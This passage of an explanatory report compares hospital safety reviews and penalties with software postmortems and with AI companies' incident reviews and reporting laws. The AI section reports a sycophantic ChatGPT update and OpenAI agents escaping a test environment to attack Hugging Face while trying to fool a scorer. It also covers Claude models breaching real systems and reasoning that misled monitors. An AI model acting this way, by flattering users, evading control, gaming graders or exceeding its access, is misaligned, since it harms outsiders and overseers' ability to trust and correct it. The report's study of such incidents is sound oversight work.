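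On 16 September 2025, NHS England announced that it would develop a replacement framework that does not require every event to be wholly preventable. It planned to spend about six months exploring alternatives before setting out further plans. The old framework remains in force, and NHS England still used the 2018 list for the count it made in April 2026.

### What would make a penalty informative

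A penalty gives a hospital useful information if an unsafe hospital is much more likely to pay than a safe one, and if the surest way to stop paying is to injure fewer patients. Medicare's penalty does poorly by both criteria, but several changes would improve it.

Independent checking of infection counts matters most because every other calculation depends on them. Ryan and colleagues want clearer rules on when to test for infections, tougher audits, and heavier consequences for hospitals that fail them. According to the California Hospital Association, a hospital that has no waiver and submits no data on an infection already gets the worst possible score for it. This discourages hospitals from withholding data but does not address undercounting. Some specialists propose counting all bloodstream infections that begin in hospital, and *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for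 performance measure* presents the argument that this outcome is objective. Laboratory results are hard to dispute, but the count would still depend on staff ordering blood tests.

To reduce the role of luck, CMS could use more years of data and a statistical method called shrinkage, which pulls a hospital's result towards the average when there is little evidence. One simple version adds the same number, say four, to both the reported and the predicted infections. Hospital Y's ratio then falls from 1.75 to 11/8, or about 1.4. The ratio for a hospital ten times as large, with 70 reported infections and 40 predicted, would fall only to 74/44, or about 1.7. But shrinkage makes it harder to identify a small hospital with a real problem, and with older data included, managers get less credit for recent improvements.

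Comparing hospitals with similar ones, as Ryan and colleagues suggest, would reduce unfair penalties on teaching and safety-net hospitals. But it could also excuse worse care for poor patients if all the hospitals that treat them are understaffed. Adjusting for specific medical risks, such as emergency surgery, is less likely to do so.

The penalty should also depend on how poorly a hospital performs. Gai cites a proposal for graduated penalties, under which Hospitals X and Y would pay nearly the same amount and the worst hospitals would pay much more. A fixed standard, announced before the measurement period begins, would let every hospital avoid the penalty by improving enough to meet it. Either change would need Congress's approval, because the law sets the penalty at 1% and applies it to the worst-performing quarter of hospitals.

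Payment is best tied to harms that hospitals know how to prevent, and to the steps that prevent them. For example, removing a catheter as soon as a patient can manage without it prevents infections. But the current measure compares infections with the number predicted from days of catheter use, so a hospital that halves both may score no better. Ryan and colleagues propose rewarding hospitals directly for reducing catheter use.

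## Blameless postmortems in software compared with hospital reviews

Most software companies face no outside penalty like Medicare's when their systems fail. A company whose website breaks usually decides for itself how to investigate and what to change. Many companies now use a blameless postmortem, a written review of causes and fixes that doesn't fault individuals. The idea came partly from patient safety, but software companies adopted it without most of the outside checks that hospitals face.

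### From an anaesthetist's essay to Etsy

Richard Cook was an anaesthetist and safety researcher at the University of Chicago. He also worked as a software engineer early and late in his career, according to an obituary by Adaptive Capacity Labs. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay on patient safety, Cook argued, much as Reason had, that an accident needs several small faults to combine, so it has no single root cause. But he was more pessimistic than Reason about remedies. He thought the mix of faults keeps changing, so an identical accident is already very unlikely, and fixes aimed at the last accident mostly make the system more complicated.

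John Allspaw, an engineer who worked on large websites, came across Cook's essay in 2009. On his blog, Kitchen Soap, he called it required reading for his industry (*How Complex Systems Fail*, 2009). The following year he reprinted it in a book on running websites, with an introduction recalling that he first thought Cook had written it specifically for people in his field (Allspaw and Cook, 2010). He went on to read Reason and Dekker, and recommended their ideas to other engineers in Kitchen Soap's *Resilience Engineering* (2011), while noting that accidents in his field "don't actually harm or kill people".

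In May 2012 Allspaw described the blameless postmortems at Etsy, an online marketplace, in a post he later republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who had contributed to a failure could explain what they did, saw, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. Allspaw argued that people who expect punishment leave out what managers need to know, which is also the reasoning behind no-blame reporting in hospitals.

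Allspaw denied that blameless postmortems freed engineers from responsibility, because they had to help prevent the next failure. He called the policy a just culture and relied on front-line engineers to say where acceptable behaviour ended. This answers Dekker's question about who draws the line, but Allspaw did not say what should happen to an engineer who crosses it.

### How Google writes a postmortem

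The best-known instructions come from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture* and a second Google chapter of the same name describe roughly these steps:

1. **Trigger.** Teams decide in advance which incidents need a review. Typical triggers are long downtime, any loss of data, slow recovery, and a failure that automatic monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the incident can also request a review.
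2. **Timeline.** Google's software copies the sequence of events and the chat logs into a template, and everyone involved helps to write the rest.
3. **Causes.** The writers look for weaknesses that allowed the failure. They assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.
4. **Wording.** The document does not single out culprits. In one example, an engineer named Sandy has missed a training course, and a colleague demands to know why Sandy's manager allowed it. Google's improved version says that "the on-caller", the engineer on emergency duty, missed the course, and suggests making it compulsory before anyone takes on that duty.
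5. **Action items.** Each fix has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that somebody can check. "Make humans less error-prone" does not qualify.
6. **Review and publication.** Senior engineers check whether the analysis goes deep enough and the fixes are adequate. The team then shares the document widely within the company and adds it to a searchable archive.

A mistyped command is a typical subject. In 2017 someone at Amazon entered one input incorrectly and removed more servers than intended from the company's storage service, according to Amazon's report, quoted in a collection of incident reports at BYU, an American university. A short postmortem for a similar, invented outage might read:

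| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Customers of an online shop could not pay for 48 minutes |
| Impact | About 2,400 failed orders, no data lost |
| Timeline | 14:02: the on-call engineer means to remove 4 of 50 payment servers and types 40. 14:04: payments start to fail. 14:13: first alert. 14:20: the engineer finds the mistake and begins restoring the servers. 14:52: payments work again |
| Contributing causes | The command accepted any number without asking for confirmation. The alert took nine minutes. Nobody had practised restarting so many servers at once |
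| Action items | Make the command refuse to remove more than 10% of servers (Priya, high priority, due in one week). Send an alert within two minutes of payments failing (Tom, high, two weeks). Practise a full restart every three months (Ana, medium, first one next month) |

The postmortem names the people responsible for the fixes but identifies the engineer who typed the command only by role. The first fix works like Leape's bar code because it will stop the next person who types an extra zero.

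### Six differences from a hospital

| Question | Hospital | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed, and does anyone tell them? | A patient. English hospitals have a legal duty to explain serious harm, but often do it badly | Usually customers, who lose time, money or data. Laws require notice of some data breaches, but explaining an ordinary outage is usually voluntary |
| Can anyone reverse the damage? | Often not | Usually, except for leaked or permanently lost data |
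| Do failures recur? | Yes, even those that the NHS calls never events | Yes, sometimes within weeks |
| Do staff hold a licence? | Doctors and nurses do, and can lose it | Most engineers don't need one |
| Does the law protect what staff say? | Strongly for HSSIB's witnesses and American patient safety organisations, weakly for an ordinary NHS review | Usually not, unless lawyers run the investigation |
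| Who checks the fixes? | The hospital, and sometimes inspectors | Usually only the company |

Blamelessness is safe in software mainly because many failures are reversible. According to Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, new versions of programs and changes to settings triggered 68% of the company's outages from 2010 to 2017. Engineers can often undo such changes within minutes. A cause missed in a software review will probably lead to another outage, while one missed in a hospital review may lead to another death.

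Software postmortems also depend less on people admitting their errors, because computers usually record who entered which command and when. A hospital may never discover a drug error whose effects look like the patient's illness. But logs do not show why the engineer expected the command to work, so Allspaw's reason for protecting engineers still applies.

Honesty is less risky for software engineers than for clinicians because engineers, who might lose a job, have no licence to lose and can keep working in their profession. But an engineer dismissed for dangerous conduct can start work elsewhere without any regulator knowing. The weak legal protection is a reason not to follow Google's advice to publish widely, because a frank document that thousands of employees have read could become evidence in a lawsuit against the company.

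### Whether postmortems prevent repeat failures

Both Google chapters state that postmortems have made Google's services more reliable, but neither gives figures. Their best evidence is one case. Google's automated system for retiring machines once received an empty list of machines to wipe, treated it as "no filter", and erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Reinstalling the machines took two days, although few users noticed. A similar failure three years later did much less damage, which Google credits to the fixes from the first postmortem. That explanation is plausible, but a company can choose which cases to publish.

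Studies of other companies show that failures often recur:

- *Mining Root Cause Knowledge* covers more than 2,000 investigations of serious failures in cloud services. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022) found that repeats continued throughout the period and took about as long to resolve as new failures.
- At a Microsoft email service, 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days, according to *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023).
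- *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) found a close match in the past for 18.8% of incidents, while 10.7% were entirely new.
- Of the software failures in the news that *FAIL* (2024) analysed, 85% resembled an earlier one, and 77% resembled one at the same organisation.

The percentages differ so much partly because each study defined similarity differently, and journalists may be keener to report a company's second failure than its first. None of the studies compared teams that write postmortems with teams that don't, so they can't show how many repeat failures postmortems prevent.

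The most detailed evidence concerns what happens to the fixes. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) followed 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The reports contained 1,362 action items, of which 30% had no link to any tracked work. Engineers may have completed some of those anyway, but this is hard to check.

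Of the 810 tracked tasks, Wikimedia had completed 72.6% and abandoned 10.9%, mostly because circumstances had changed. The rest were still open. The completion rate was higher than the 61.6% for a sample of Wikimedia's other tasks, largely because fewer of the tracked tasks were duplicates or invalid. But the median tracked task took 68 days to close, compared with 29 days for other work, and a quarter took more than 447 days. These times exclude open tasks, so the real delays are longer. If failures at Wikimedia return as fast as those at the Microsoft email service, many will recur before anyone finishes the fix.

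Pope and Sillito tracked changes only until engineers added them to the code, and did not measure whether the changes worked. Wikimedia's record still looks good compared with that of the American hospitals in the inspector general's study, which seldom changed anything after injuries they knew about. The comparison is rough because Pope and Sillito started with incidents that someone had already written up.

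Where reviews are informal, engineers say the same problems recur. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten engineers at a national space research centre, all of whom had seen failures recur. The centre had no regular process for learning from them. Junior staff relied on one senior colleague's memory, and fixes stayed within the team that made them. An engineer at another organisation said that action items went into a wiki or an email, and that he or she did not know whether anyone followed them up. These accounts suggest that a formal process would help, but 15 interviews in total cannot show by how much.

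A large company could get a better answer by giving randomly chosen teams protected time to finish their action items, then comparing how many failures recur in those teams and in the others.

### What engineers criticise

The most common complaint is that fixes go unfinished. ACM Queue describes a familiar scene in which everyone nods at the proposed fixes, someone photographs the whiteboard, and the team leaves. To address this, Google records each fix in the same system as its other software bugs and monitors how many of them its teams close. Twice a year it holds a "FixIt" week, with small prizes for the engineers who close the most. Giving fixes a high priority may not be enough, since at Wikimedia a task's priority had no overall correlation with how long it stayed open.

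Others doubt that people can avoid blaming each other. TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does* describes a company whose reviews stayed hostile despite efforts to improve them. A senior vice president was holding a separate weekly meeting at which managers had to explain outages and "take responsibility", so they arrived with evidence against each other. The article recommends admitting that people want to blame someone and steering the discussion back to causes. It offers little more than a TED talk to support its claim that evolution has wired humans for blame, but the vice president's meeting shows convincingly that a rule about writing postmortems does not control what executives do elsewhere.

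Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems*, a blog post by a software practitioner, argues the opposite, that companies have become too blameless. It argues that aviation and healthcare need to protect staff because their accidents are rare and terrible, and because official bodies change the rules afterward. In its view, software failures are frequent and mostly minor, and teams sometimes forget the fixes, so quality depends on each failure being somebody's fault. The consequences would usually be mild, but an engineer who, to improve their own performance rating, released software during a ban on changes and caused a two-day outage would be fired.

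The post is wrong about healthcare, where injuries are common and many lead to no change. It is right that a company with no outside inspector needs someone to answer for the fixes, but naming an owner for each fix achieves that without deciding who caused the failure. The post also proposes firing anyone who hides information, which works only if managers find out.

Tan and Arnott (2021), in *The Elephant in the Blameless War Room*, see no conflict between blamelessness and accountability. They want engineers to take responsibility for improving reliability, and companies to keep outages separate from performance reviews. They say that before holding someone accountable, a manager should ask whether expectations were clear, whether the person lacked skill or honest effort, whether they had received regular feedback, and what else contributed. O'Reilly's guide to incident reviews, *Embracing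 the Human Elements*, likewise does not tolerate gross negligence. In practice, many advocates of blameless reviews accept something close to just culture, though their guidance on what conduct is unacceptable is much less detailed than that in the hospital tools.

The assumption that everyone meant well is also unsafe when someone might have caused the failure deliberately. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted volunteer had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux computers. A company that suspects something similar needs a security investigation, just as the Countess of Chester Hospital needed a police investigation.

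### Decisions above the engineers

Postmortems can also miss the decisions that put engineers in a difficult position. Cook wrote that organisations are often deliberately vague about how much risk they will accept to meet their targets, which leaves front-line staff to decide through their actions. In the invented outage, the reviewers find that the command had no limit, but they don't ask whether a manager had postponed adding one to launch a new product sooner, or had cut the team that maintained the command.

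Engineers tend to propose changes they can make themselves. At Wikimedia, more than half of the code changes made after incidents were to a single collection of server settings. Such changes may be what was needed, but they cannot fix staffing problems such as a hiring freeze.

The guides offer partial remedies. When failures recur, Google tells teams to ask whether new features are taking priority over reliability, and Tan and Arnott suggest using incidents to plan staffing. Google has also begun to look for hazards before anything breaks. In *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. They use the case to argue for safety engineering, on the grounds that a major outage can happen without any single component failing. Studying the whole system in advance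 should reveal more than repairing the last fault. But neither reviewing incidents nor looking for hazards in advance obliges an executive to accept the findings, and a software company usually has no equivalent of a public inquiry into why an executive rejected them.

### Why medicine's problems are less visible in software

Medicine changed course partly because people outside hospitals kept finding harm. Researchers reviewed patients' records, bereaved parents campaigned, and inquiries questioned executives under oath. Software has few such critics. An outage may delay a million people by ten minutes each, a large loss in total, but none of them has much reason to demand an inquiry. Salesforce's *From Blame to Blameless* recounts that the business software company dropped the word "postmortem" because "No one died".

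Software companies also have less trouble with people who persistently break rules, because they can often build the rule into the system. For example, a program can block the release of code that nobody has reviewed, whereas a surgeon can still walk past a hand-gel dispenser without using it. Automatic enforcement prevents many of the kinds of violations that led Wachter and Pronovost to propose penalties. It doesn't stop managers from ignoring warnings or leaving fixes unfunded, and the lack of scandals about such managers is weak evidence that software companies have solved that problem.

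These advantages shrink as more depends on software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many needed repair by hand, and hospitals had to postpone operations.

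## How AI companies review their own incidents

AI companies write postmortems much as other software companies do, but some of their failures are not faults in code. A model can run as engineers built it and still flatter a distressed user or break into an outside computer system. Reviewers then have to explain both the model's behaviour, which came from training rather than programming, and the decisions of the people who trained, tested and released it. Four reviews from 2025 and 2026 explain the technical failures in detail but give much less information about who made the decisions behind them.

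### The four incidents

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), four days later.

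Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is closest to an ordinary software postmortem. The company's Claude models intermittently gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the symptoms of the three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often.

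In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Its agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

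OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its diagnosis.

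### What the reviews contain

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 | METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Sycophantic ChatGPT update | Three faults that worsened Claude's answers | Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Four incidents of unauthorised access by Claude models |
| Who investigated | OpenAI | Anthropic | Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist | Anthropic, with a METR investigation to follow |
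| Evidence | Test results, user ratings, testers' comments | User complaints, server and test data | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Transcripts, experiments that reran the models, analysis of their internal activity |
| Causes named | Training changes that together weakened a check on sycophancy, no test for it, too much trust in user ratings | Three infrastructure faults, and tests that missed them | Impossible tasks, large budgets and contact between agents | Configuration error, biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, gaps in testing and training |
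| Decisions traced to a role | No | No | Not part of the investigation | No |
| Affected outsiders told | Users, through public posts | Users, through a status page and the postmortem | Not part of the investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | Yes, all affected organisations |
| Fixes followed up | Update withdrawn, other changes promised | Faults fixed and monitored, better tests promised | Not part of the investigation | Newer models tested, with fewer but still frequent harmful actions in a simulation |

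The companies' technical evidence is generally good, and they admit where they were slow. In 2025 Anthropic's own tests missed the decline that users were complaining about, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not connect them with a routine change to how the system distributed requests. The complaints therefore worked like hospital incident reports, which help only if somebody can trace them to a cause. Anthropic was prompt once it had found the faults. On 12 September it promised a postmortem in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and it published the postmortem five days later.

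The METR and Redwood investigation is the only one of the four by outsiders, and OpenAI set its limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether safeguards were adequate or whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI let them study the agents in depth but not the organisation around them, which is roughly the reverse of what happened at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where executives asked outside reviewers to examine the unit but not the suspected crime.

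Even within those limits, the investigators could not read everything themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of the material, although it had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They checked samples by hand but expected that some errors remained.

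OpenAI's own report covers more of the organisation but also has gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. This matters because clearer instructions might have changed what the agents did. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible.

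Follow-up is the weakest part of all four reviews, partly because companies publish them so soon. At Wikimedia, the median fix after an incident took 68 days, so a review published within a week can contain little more than promises. OpenAI did publish results from sycophancy tests with GPT-5 in August 2025, suggesting it kept at least one of its promises. Outsiders can also check, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) did when it compared OpenAI's statements with its actions three months after the update. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI wrote that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood did not test that claim. A second report six months later, listing which fixes the company had finished and whether they worked, would be more useful than a longer list of plans.

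### Just culture questions about the ChatGPT update

The ChatGPT update is a good example to which to apply the questions hospitals use to judge conduct, because OpenAI disclosed a decision as well as a fault. Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the few users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Someone had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions, and OpenAI later called its choice to launch "the wrong call".

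| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What the public record cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend harm? | Nothing suggests it | Nothing of importance |
| Did anyone knowingly break a safety rule? | Problems such as sycophancy did not formally block a launch at the time | Whether staff had an informal rule about testers' doubts |
| Did the decision-maker see the risk? | Staff had discussed sycophancy for a while, but testers were more worried about tone and style | Who heard the doubts, how strongly testers expressed them, and whether anyone linked them to sycophancy |
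| Might a similarly qualified colleague have done the same? | Tests and user ratings favoured a launch | What colleagues advised, and how managers had treated such doubts before |
| Were there mitigating circumstances? | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy | Whether deadlines, competition or short staffing affected the decision |

In Marx's scheme, the disclosed facts about the launch best fit at-risk behaviour, since the decision-maker apparently believed that good results justified the risk. The launch was not a human error, because somebody chose it. Marx would have managers coach that person and remove the reason for the choice. OpenAI did something similar for the whole company when it promised to let testers' concerns block a launch even if the measurements looked good. Calling the decision reckless would require evidence that the person knew of a serious and unjustified risk,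 and OpenAI has published none.

The result of the substitution test depends on how often testers had raised such doubts and how often they had been right. If they had found something slightly off in ten of the previous 20 updates, and nine of those ten had turned out fine, a careful manager could reasonably have launched this one. If they had complained about only two, and both had gone badly, the same decision would be much harder to defend. OpenAI's account is consistent with either history. The company could settle the question internally by showing the evidence to experienced launch managers who do not know which update it concerns or what happened next.

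The new rule also changes how a reviewer using a hospital-style tool would judge the next case. A manager who overrides testers' serious concerns without following the new process would now commit a violation, even if the update proved harmless.

### Where to place fault when a model acted

When a nurse gives the wrong drug, reviewers can ask what the nurse knew and what conditions the hospital had created. In the 2026 incidents, a model rather than a person carried out the attack, but people had chosen its training, task and safeguards. Reviewers can place the fault with the people running the test, the model, or those who set the conditions.

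In the most serious Claude incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database. Anthropic at first emphasised how the test was run. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had monitored the test closely enough to notice. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models act as their developers intend. On that view, the main remedy is to isolate and monitor tests properly.

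By September, Anthropic had also found fault with the model. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. Stronger hints that the systems were real changed what the model wrote but did not significantly change what it did. For the most part, it stopped only when told unambiguously that it was on the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, a fault whose remedy is better training.

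The assessment also describes how Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had been trained on exercises that reward a model for accepting failure instead of working around a legitimate obstacle. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose the more usable version. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. If that decision was at fault, the company needs to change how it weighs usability against safety training, and who has the final say.

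All three explanations can be true at once, and each points to a different remedy, as Dekker argued about the British surgeon in New Zealand. A hospital hires nurses whose habits and character formed largely elsewhere, but an AI company produces its model's tendencies itself. Biased reasoning in a model is therefore a kind of latent condition. Reviewers can trace the blame for it back to the company only if they investigate the training, which METR and Redwood could not do at OpenAI. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and study how a model's "motives" arose from training and deployment, according to The Decoder.

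A review that looks only at the conditions can miss problems in the model's conduct. The incidents probably would not have happened without the configuration error, but the error seemed a satisfying explanation before anyone had closely examined what the model did. Isolating the tests would not have corrected the model's tendency to take harmful actions whenever it judged that its surroundings were simulated.

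An AI company can apply the substitution test much more directly than a hospital can, because it can put other models in a similar situation and count how often they behave the same way. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other Claude models. Mythos 5 did so far more often, but every model did so in some runs, so the cause is not confined to one model. The differences between models are more informative than the exact rates, because the simulation was designed to provoke misbehaviour and some models correctly judged it to be fake.

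The argument that people speak more honestly when unafraid has no obvious equivalent for a model. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described their question as private, compared with 13%, but Anthropic considered the effect small, and it does not show that the model was afraid. A more practical problem is that a model's explanation can mislead reviewers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. Reviewers therefore need a reliable record of what the model did. At OpenAI, even that record was imperfect because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

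Punishing a model also makes little sense, though withdrawing one can protect people. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model in the Hugging Face attack on 25 July and locked it away. This was a reasonable precaution, but as a result the METR and Redwood investigators could not question the model or rerun it in altered conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

### The case for blameless reviews

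In its July account, Anthropic invoked "a blameless postmortem culture". The company acted quickly. It began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything wrong, so the public might never have learned of the incidents if Anthropic's staff had kept quiet.

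The September assessment is also unusually candid. Anthropic admitted it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It also disclosed the choice between the two versions of Mythos 5, which no outsider could have discovered from the incident. Employees who expected to lose their jobs over that choice would have had good reason to leave it out.

Anthropic made mistakes because it moved quickly. Its first search missed a set of transcripts, including some covering a fourth incident from January, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The affected organisations were still better off with an early, incomplete warning than with a complete one two months later, provided the company corrected it.

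These reviews cannot show that blamelessness produced the candour, because companies choose which reviews to publish and have other reasons to be open. OpenAI published its detailed account of the ChatGPT update after public criticism. Willison (2025) welcomed that account as similar to a good outage postmortem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's. The post also recalled that Willison had called OpenAI's earlier account "relatively thin".

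A company can also use a review to defend its reputation. Anthropic's July account ended by listing differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that Anthropic's most recent model had stopped when it identified its target as real. In September Anthropic reported that the stop may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

### The case that blameless reviews protect leaders

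A blameless review is meant to protect the engineer who admits a mistake. These reviews also protect whoever approved the launch or chose the model from having to answer for the decision, because the only decision-maker mentioned is "we". OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch", and Anthropic also used "we" when describing its choice of the more usable Mythos 5. Neither company said which role had the final say or whether anyone in the company had objected.

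OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident mentions roles but is most specific about junior ones. On 27 June responders followed a monitoring alert to unauthorised activity by agents, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server, and shut the server down. According to the report, the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The report does not state who approved the restart or what they knew.

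OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to pause a test, so those rules were probably unclear in June. If so, the on-call staff were in much the same position as a nurse without a workable protocol, and the people who should have written the rules are more responsible than the staff, even though the staff may seem to have made the crucial mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It was still reviewing its handling of such incidents when it published the report.

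Companies have good reasons to keep names out of a public review. A job title can identify one person, who may then face abuse for a decision that several people shared. Staff may also be less frank if they expect the public to read what they said about their boss. But a company can withhold names and still explain which level of management made a decision, what information those managers had and what they were trying to achieve. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether leaders ignored a warning or never received it. The company needs better escalation if the warning never reached them, but may need different leaders or stricter limits on their discretion if they ignored it.

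METR's planned investigation of the Claude incidents could go further than its work at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to let employees share confidential information and gave METR an initial eight weeks, which either side can propose to extend. The terms of outside reviews still vary greatly. That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, though it removed nothing.

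## Outside checks and protection for staff who raise concerns at AI companies

An AI company usually agrees the terms of an outside review with the reviewer, so it can avoid a review it doesn't want. Hospitals have less choice, and AI companies are starting to lose some of theirs. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report the most serious incidents to a public body, much as the Institute of Medicine wanted hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to state governments. California also protects some employees who report danger, as British whistleblowing law protects hospital staff. Evaluators now work inside two AI companies, rather like hospital inspectors, but at the companies' invitation. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, much as England's Care Quality Commission can prosecute an NHS trust.

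### Duties to report serious incidents

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Same threshold | Those whose models pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
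| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU could fine it $600 million. Like the £1,250 fines for breaching the duty of candour, the American penalties are too small to deter a large organisation.

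The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds of incident: serious harm after someone tampers with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures someone, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one user, the developer would probably not have to report it in California. The EU's definition includes even a single death that a model indirectly led to.

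It is unclear whether the California law applies to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in injured nobody, so only the fourth category might fit. That category covers only deception of the developer that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill, not of whether they would deceive OpenAI, and a lawyer could argue either side. In such cases, the developer is the first to judge whether it has anything to report.

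According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York will ask companies reporting an incident for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of these items requires the company to say what caused the incident or what it has changed. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also report causes and submit a final report after resolving the incident, which is closer to a hospital's learning review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

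The public may learn little from the American reports, because California's SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, according to the news organisation CalMatters. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Secrecy may make companies more willing to report borderline cases, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether a particular company reported anything.

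New York's law could become more demanding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's but also gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace such state laws, including these two.

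### Which disclosures the law protects

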